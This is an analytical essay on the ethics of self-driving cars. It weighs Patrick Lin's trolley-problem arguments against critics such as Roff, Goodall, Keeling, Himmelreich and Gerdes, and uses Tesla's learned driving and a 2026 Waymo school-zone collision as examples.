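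In Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, Lin said that some automakers "simply deny that ethics is a real problem", even though they make ethical judgment calls all the time when they decide what objects a car will detect, how it will predict their movements and how it should react. He had worked with Ford, Tesla and others but couldn't discuss the details, so readers can't check his claim against particular companies.

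Daimler's public statements come close to fitting this argument. According to Ethics Alarms, an executive told Car and Driver in 2016 that a self-driving Mercedes would protect its passengers no matter what. After criticism, the company denied that its engineers or software had any right to judge what a person's life is worth, and said it focused on avoiding dilemmas altogether. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes a similar position among manufacturers generally, who would say they are programming cars to be safe, not programming trolley problems.

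Calling a car "safe" doesn't specify how much speed it should give up for safety. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, told Berk that this trade-off affects "99% of the moral questions" about self-driving cars. Mobileye can adjust its software so that a sports car drives more aggressively than a minivan, which means choosing how much weight to give a risk.

Obeying traffic law also involves trade-offs. The car in Lin's Atlantic article stopped for a branch, but Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Drivers are also legally required not to obstruct traffic, so the company had to decide which rule should take priority.

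### Cars that learn from human drivers

Lin's chapter assumes that a programmer writes the cost function. Tesla has largely abandoned that approach. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk he gave as head of the company's AI team, Elluswamy (2025) described a single neural network that takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. One reason for the change was that "codifying human values is really difficult". He gave the example of a puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. The answer is obvious to a person looking at an empty road, but a programmer would need one number for the unpleasantness of the puddle and another for the risk of the oncoming lane, and both would have to work on every road.

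In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and that they learn human values by training on human data. This is a clear admission from a carmaker that routine driving is full of value judgments, as Lin argues. But Tesla's system is a problem for his first two premises. A network that turns video into steering commands doesn't have to list the possible actions and score them, and it may contain no number that represents a cyclist. Engineers can describe its behavior as if it followed weights only if that behavior is consistent enough, which isn't guaranteed.

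The premise that people must supply the values is better supported. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* (2024) distinguishes systems in which programmers state the values explicitly from neural networks, which learn them implicitly. People still choose what a network learns from. Elluswamy said that Tesla selects a small share of the enormous amount of driving data its fleet produces for training. His team also tests newer networks by replaying old failures, including one in which the car was "maybe a bit too close to the pedestrian". Classifying that as a failure required someone to judge how close a car should come to a pedestrian.

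Human driving is a doubtful guide to crash dilemmas, though. Few drivers ever face one, and those who do act on reflex, so a network trained on their crashes might just learn to copy their reflexes. Lin thinks that acting on reflex excuses a person but that a company can't use the same excuse.

Engineers have more reason to see what the car does in a staged emergency when there are no weights to look up in the code. Tesla's simulator can take a recorded drive and make another vehicle cut across the car's path, so it could presumably stage a forced choice too. The result would be harder to interpret than in the invented cyclist example, where one pair of weights produced both the polite shift and the fatal choice. If a learned network hits a simulated cyclist, engineers know what it does in that scene, but they would have to test separately how much room it gives cyclists in normal traffic.

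### A collision outside a school

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl crossing a street near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a line of traffic and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone.

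Waymo defended the car's reaction in a statement quoted in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). It said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 miles per hour before contact. Using a computer model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

Critics asked why the car had been going 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and avoided the panic stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution". NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a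 child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

A rough calculation from Waymo's figures, which was not part of either investigation, suggests that a small difference in speed mattered a great deal. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, in this case at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 miles per hour the square is 225, so a car braking just as hard from the same spot would have stopped before reaching the girl.

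Neither agency describes a choice between victims, and the car had no occupant to protect. Slowing down would have delayed the car and anyone behind it by a few seconds, so the dispute is over how much delay to accept on a street where a child might run out. The car's speed alone doesn't reveal how Waymo had set that priority. The car was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, which could reflect caution, or it might still have been speeding up after just making a left turn. To that extent the crash supports the premise that ordinary driving hides a car's values. But people started arguing about those values because of an ordinary accident that involved no forced choice.

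## The philosophers' alternative and what Lin conceded

Some philosophers and engineers think ordinary accidents like the one in Santa Monica are the right cases to study. They agree with Lin that driving software contains moral choices but deny that trolley cases are a good way to examine those choices. Their criticism is harder to answer than the complaint that trolley cases are fake, because these critics accept most of what Lin believes about driving.

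### One choice or many

In Lin's cases the car makes a single choice, and the outcomes are usually certain. In *The folly of trolleys*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Heather Roff (2018) objected that self-driving cars don't work this way. She expected them to use something like a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices without fully knowing its situation.

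The model has a set of possible states of the world and a set of actions. On a road, a state might include where everyone is and what they are about to do. The car can't observe the state directly, because its sensors have limited range, objects block their view, and the scene changes while the computer is processing it. The car therefore keeps a belief, which gives each possible state a probability. When the car acts, the world moves to a new state, and the car receives a reward or penalty and updates its belief from new observations.

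A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy has the highest expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roff's example is a tired writer with a paper to finish. A nap would be the best choice for the next hour, but the writer will get more sleep overall if she drinks coffee, finishes the paper and goes to bed early.

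In practice, a car can delay a decision until it has more information, whereas trolley cases begin when it is too late to wait. A car that detects what may be a child between two parked vans can slow down a little, look again half a second later and decide then.

Roff's second objection is that a car that learns by trial and error would have to practice dilemmas hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would have to mark the right answer each time. Philosophers don't agree on the right answer, and she points out that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help."

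This is a good argument against using dilemmas to teach cars how to drive, but Lin used them to examine moral principles. In a Forbes essay that Roff quotes, he wrote that the trolley problem helps us work out whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Roff accepts that philosophers can use cases this way. Under her own approach, engineers must still choose the rewards and decide what happens when two objectives conflict, which she calls a "value choice". That is close to Lin's premise that people must stipulate the weights. She would rather people thought about other effects of the technology, such as whether shops that deliver by self-driving car will serve rich neighborhoods and neglect poor ones.

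John Basl and Jeff Behrends develop the point about training in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. They reject most of the usual objections to trolley cases. A philosopher can answer the objection that the cases ignore legal liability by specifying who would be liable, and the objection that they ignore uncertainty by giving the switch an 80 percent chance of working. They accept the objection that, in machine learning, training a car for one situation can change how it behaves in others.

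The philosophers imagine two programmers arguing over how much of the training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. Suppose (with invented numbers) that including more of these crashes would save four lives a year in dilemmas but make the car slightly worse in ordinary traffic, causing ten more deaths a year. A programmer who has learned from the trolley problem to save as many lives as possible should leave the extra crashes out, even if the car will then occasionally hit five people instead of one.

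Basl and Behrends list Lin's 2013 Atlantic article among works that would program a car to follow the verdict on a trolley case. This is a little unfair to Lin, who later denied that engineers should translate philosophical problems literally. But their argument weakens his demand that programmers prepare for every foreseeable scenario, since preparing for a rare one may make the car handle common ones worse.

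### From certain outcomes to uncertain ones

A car that is uncertain about what will happen still needs weights for how bad each outcome would be. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, which first appeared in 2016, Noah Goodall gives the example of a car that could change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. The car estimates a 90 percent chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, a 70 percent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 percent chance that its blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63 percent chance of a pedestrian in the road, against a 2 percent chance of a vehicle in the blind spot. If either would mean a collision (a simplification that Goodall doesn't make), the car should change lanes unless hitting the vehicle is more than 31.5 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian. Better sensors would improve the percentages, but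 they can't determine how bad each collision is.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, built a general defense on this separation. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, an agent picks the action that maximizes Σ *cr*(ωᵢ)*u*(*x*ᵢ), where ωᵢ is one way the world might be, *cr* is the agent's degree of belief in it, *x*ᵢ is the action's outcome in that world, and *u* is how good that outcome is. In a trolley case the agent knows which world is actual, so the choice depends only on *u*. Keeling concludes that trolley cases can help settle what *u* should include, which a car needs whether or not it is certain about the world. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes how real gases behave in a broad range of conditions even though no gas is ideal.

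In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. If the self-driving car brakes, he will hit and kill them, but if it accelerates into him, it will kill him and save them. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If he is right, causing the least harm can't be the only thing that matters, and a company would be wrong to make it its only goal.

But people's judgments about harms that are certain don't always carry over to harms that are only possible. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city that builds a sports stadium accepts a small risk that a construction worker will die, yet hardly anyone would kill a worker to give a city more sport. If we concluded from the certain case that no amount of entertainment can outweigh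 a life, Keeling's formula would forbid every stadium. Davnall concludes that we can't judge outcomes first and add the risk afterward.

The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.4 million when deciding which safety improvements to fund. Goodall similarly warns that paying this amount would not entitle anyone to kill a person. He suggests that the weight given to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

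That suggestion casts doubt on the premise that forced choices show a car's everyday priorities. In the example of the car and the cyclist, the same weights led the car to give the cyclist room on an ordinary road and to make the fatal choice in a crash. If the weights change with the probability of death, we can infer little from the crash about how much room the car normally gives cyclists. Keeling's defense avoids this problem because he uses trolley cases only to find out which considerations matter, not how much each one counts. He also concedes that the cases fail as direct instructions for a crash, since a car won't know everything they stipulate and engineers increasingly rely on learned behavior instead of explicit rules.

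Some philosophers doubt that intuitions about these cases are reliable even for this modest purpose. Most people object to pushing a large man off a bridge to stop a trolley, but many accept dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor, and it is hard to see why the method should matter morally. These philosophers think ethicists should distrust their reactions to individual crashes and start from more general principles. Their criticism applies most strongly to the Moral Machine, which collects exactly those reactions. It applies less to Lin's argument about the girl and the grandmother, because he relies on a general rule against discrimination.

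### Small risks spread over many people

Goodall thinks research can start with the trolley problem but shouldn't end there. In his risk-management approach, the risk of a possible event is its magnitude multiplied by its probability. The ethical questions are how to set the magnitudes and who should bear the risks. The method always produces a recommendation, and investigators can trace the calculation after a crash.

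The approach gives usable answers to questions that don't come up in trolley cases. Besides the $9.4 million for a death, Goodall cites an official value of $13.30 for an hour of a traveler's time. At those rates, delaying one person by five seconds costs about two cents, so it is worth doing if it lowers the risk of killing someone by more than about 2 in a billion. A company could use this calculation to decide how slowly its cars should pass a school.

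His main worked example is the Google patent in which a car behind a truck calculates whether to move into the next lane for a better view. In the patent's table, hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, which gives a penalty of 1. The four crash risks in the table add up to 6.5. But if the car was due to turn right, the disruption to its route has a penalty of 50.

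Goodall stresses that these numbers are only examples. Still, comparing two of them shows why such a table needs testing. The table assigns 50 to a certain missed turn and 100,000 to a certain collision with a pedestrian, so the car would accept a risk of up to 1 in 2,000 of hitting someone to make its turn, which no company could defend. This flaw is hard to see when the probabilities are tiny, but obvious in an imagined case that sets one item against the other. Goodall himself says that trolley cases are useful for this kind of stress test, as Lin had proposed.

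Even a table with sensible numbers can be unfair. Another patent that Goodall describes covers a maneuver like the one Lin criticized, in which a car edges away from a truck and toward a smaller vehicle. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, although nobody consulted either group. A car that keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles may hit more small, cheap ones, whose owners may be poorer. To catch such problems, Goodall borrows questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it and whether they had any say in it.

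Himmelreich, a philosopher then at Stanford, is blunter: "Extreme situations are a distraction." In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he calls it a mistake to treat the question of whom a car should hit as a trolley problem, and refers readers to his paper *Never Mind the Trolley*. He would start with a case like a crosswalk the car can't see clearly. A human driver slows down by feel and affects only the people on her route, but a company has to choose how its cars will slow down at every crosswalk they pass. A small difference in that choice can therefore add up to many injuries.

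He also doubts that a car could face a real trolley case. As Keeling summarizes the argument, a slow car has time to choose but is unlikely to be in a dilemma, while a car going fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have enough control to choose. This is partly right, but at 45 miles per hour on a dry road, a car still has about half a second in which it can steer around something but can no longer stop for it. On a slippery road, the interval is closer to a second and a half. That is very little time for a person, but a computer could use it.

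Himmelreich's most important disagreement with Lin is about who should decide how cars behave. Because people disagree deeply about moral questions, he thinks a city or a society has to reach a compromise. Lin wants companies to debate and explain their choices in advance, but the companies would still be the ones choosing. Keeling replies that public acceptance is necessary but not enough, because a majority might accept an immoral rule. That reply shows that moral argument belongs in the public debate, but not that a manufacturer should have the last word.

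### Gerdes and the social contract of the road

In a January 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, Chris Gerdes, in whose lab Lin had spent a year, proposed another way to settle most crash dilemmas. He had worked it out with colleagues at Ford. He argues that drivers already have a social contract, made up of traffic laws and courts' interpretations of them. Under this contract, everyone owes other road users a duty of care, and a driver may break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision.

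If a self-driving car always meets this duty, it will crash only when someone else fails to meet it, or because of something like a mechanical fault or a falling tree. Suppose a cyclist turns in front of the car. The car still owes him a duty of care and must do everything physically possible to avoid him, including crossing an empty lane. But it may not swerve into another car whose driver was obeying the law, because that would shift the conflict the cyclist created onto someone else.

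Gerdes and Lin both reject the idea of a car that judges whose life is worth more, and Gerdes grants that it is fair to ask what a car would do in an unavoidable collision, even if nobody programmed it for one. They disagree about whether a car may swerve into one pedestrian to avoid hitting five. Lin thinks a company could defend either choice if it has thought about its reasons. Gerdes thinks the car must not swerve into an uninvolved person, however many people are in its path. He adds that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability, which supports Lin's guess about the law.

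Gerdes's rule is simpler to program than a calculation of expected deaths, and it fits the common view that people who cause a danger should bear more of it. It works less well when the people in danger did nothing wrong. In Lin's case of the school bus that drifts into your lane, the bus driver broke the rules but the 28 children didn't. A nine-year-old who runs into the road has arguably broken them, but few people would say she should therefore bear the risk. If a tree falls, nobody created the conflict, so under the rule there is nobody to settle it with.

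Gerdes had earlier favored a different rule. According to Goodall, Gerdes and Sarah Thornton proposed in 2015 the same ranking that Urmson described for Google's cars, which puts avoiding pedestrians and cyclists ahead of avoiding other vehicles. If a cyclist turned in front of a car following that ranking, the car would swerve into the vehicle in the next lane, which Gerdes's later rule forbids. Cars following the two rules might drive identically on an ordinary day. The difference appears only in a crash dilemma, and Gerdes uses one to explain his view.

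### How safe is safe enough?

A different worry is that dilemmas take up attention that other questions deserve. In January 2015 the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, called them relevant but "overhyped". He had used a version of the trolley problem in 2012 to warn engineers against assuming there is always one right design. By the end of 2014, the question journalists, regulators and academics asked him most often was whom a car should kill. A working group he belonged to briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

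Smith thought the fundamental question was how to balance caution against urgency. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and automation might eventually prevent many of those deaths, but some people will die in the process. "How safe is safe enough?" he asked. He suggested handling emergencies by giving weights to general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane, and accepting that the rules would sometimes fail.

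His complaint describes the publicity fairly, but it is less accurate about Lin, whose first article on the subject asked much the same question as Smith did.

The question came up again in October 2025, when an interviewer at a TechCrunch conference asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot. "I think that society will," she replied, according to Streetsblog USA. She said the company talks about when, not whether, its cars will be in a fatal crash, and that it plans for one. The plan apparently includes temporarily taking cars off the road for new tests.

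In *When Waymo kills someone, it’ll be ok*, Weisberger (2025) mocked the idea that "math will make it moral". This conflates public acceptance with moral justification. Mawakana was predicting what the public would accept, and a correct prediction wouldn't show that the public was right to accept it.

Kea Wilson's reply in Streetsblog USA is more substantial. She thinks Mawakana's answer treats road deaths as a trolley problem, in which the best anyone can do is lose fewer people, when the goal should be to lose nobody. Protected bike lanes, speed limiters and automatic braking would prevent many of the situations in which a car endangers someone. She applies the same reasoning to Gerdes's cyclist, who would be safe in a lane that no car could enter. (She also writes that Gerdes would let the car plow into the cyclist, which leaves out his requirement that it do all it can to avoid him.)

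Wilson's objection has a philosophical precedent. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison refused to choose whether a single lifeboat should save five people or one. She thought the only proper question was why there weren't more lifeboats. That is a good question for people who equip ships or design streets, but cities will take years to build the lanes Wilson wants, and until then companies must decide how their cars behave on existing streets.

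### What Lin granted

Lin had conceded part of this criticism before Roff or Himmelreich published. By the end of 2016 he had said that the trolley problem is a good entry point for engineers but can hide other dilemmas, and that engineers need not translate it literally. He had also warned that surveys may mislead. Together, these remarks rule out settling a car's behavior by asking the public about trolley cases, but Lin did not concede that engineers could do without such cases.

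Besides crashes, Lin discussed privacy, advertising and hacking from 2013 on, as well as the possibility that safer cars would change who gets killed. Santa Clara University announced a talk in which he would cover "everyday decisions that create or transfer risk", including a car's choice of route. Goodall uses almost the same words for the car that edges away from a truck, so the two men disagree more about where to begin than about which problems exist.

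Nyholm started as a skeptic but came to a similar position. In 2016 he and Jilles Smids argued that trolley cases leave out risk and responsibility, which are central to real crashes. He still thinks so, but now considers the comparison useful as one method among several, partly because working out where it fails is a good way to learn what matters on the road.

In her acknowledgments, Roff thanks Lin for his feedback, so he had probably heard her argument. Limited searches found no published reply from him to Roff, Goodall or Himmelreich, and no statement by him on the subject since 2018.
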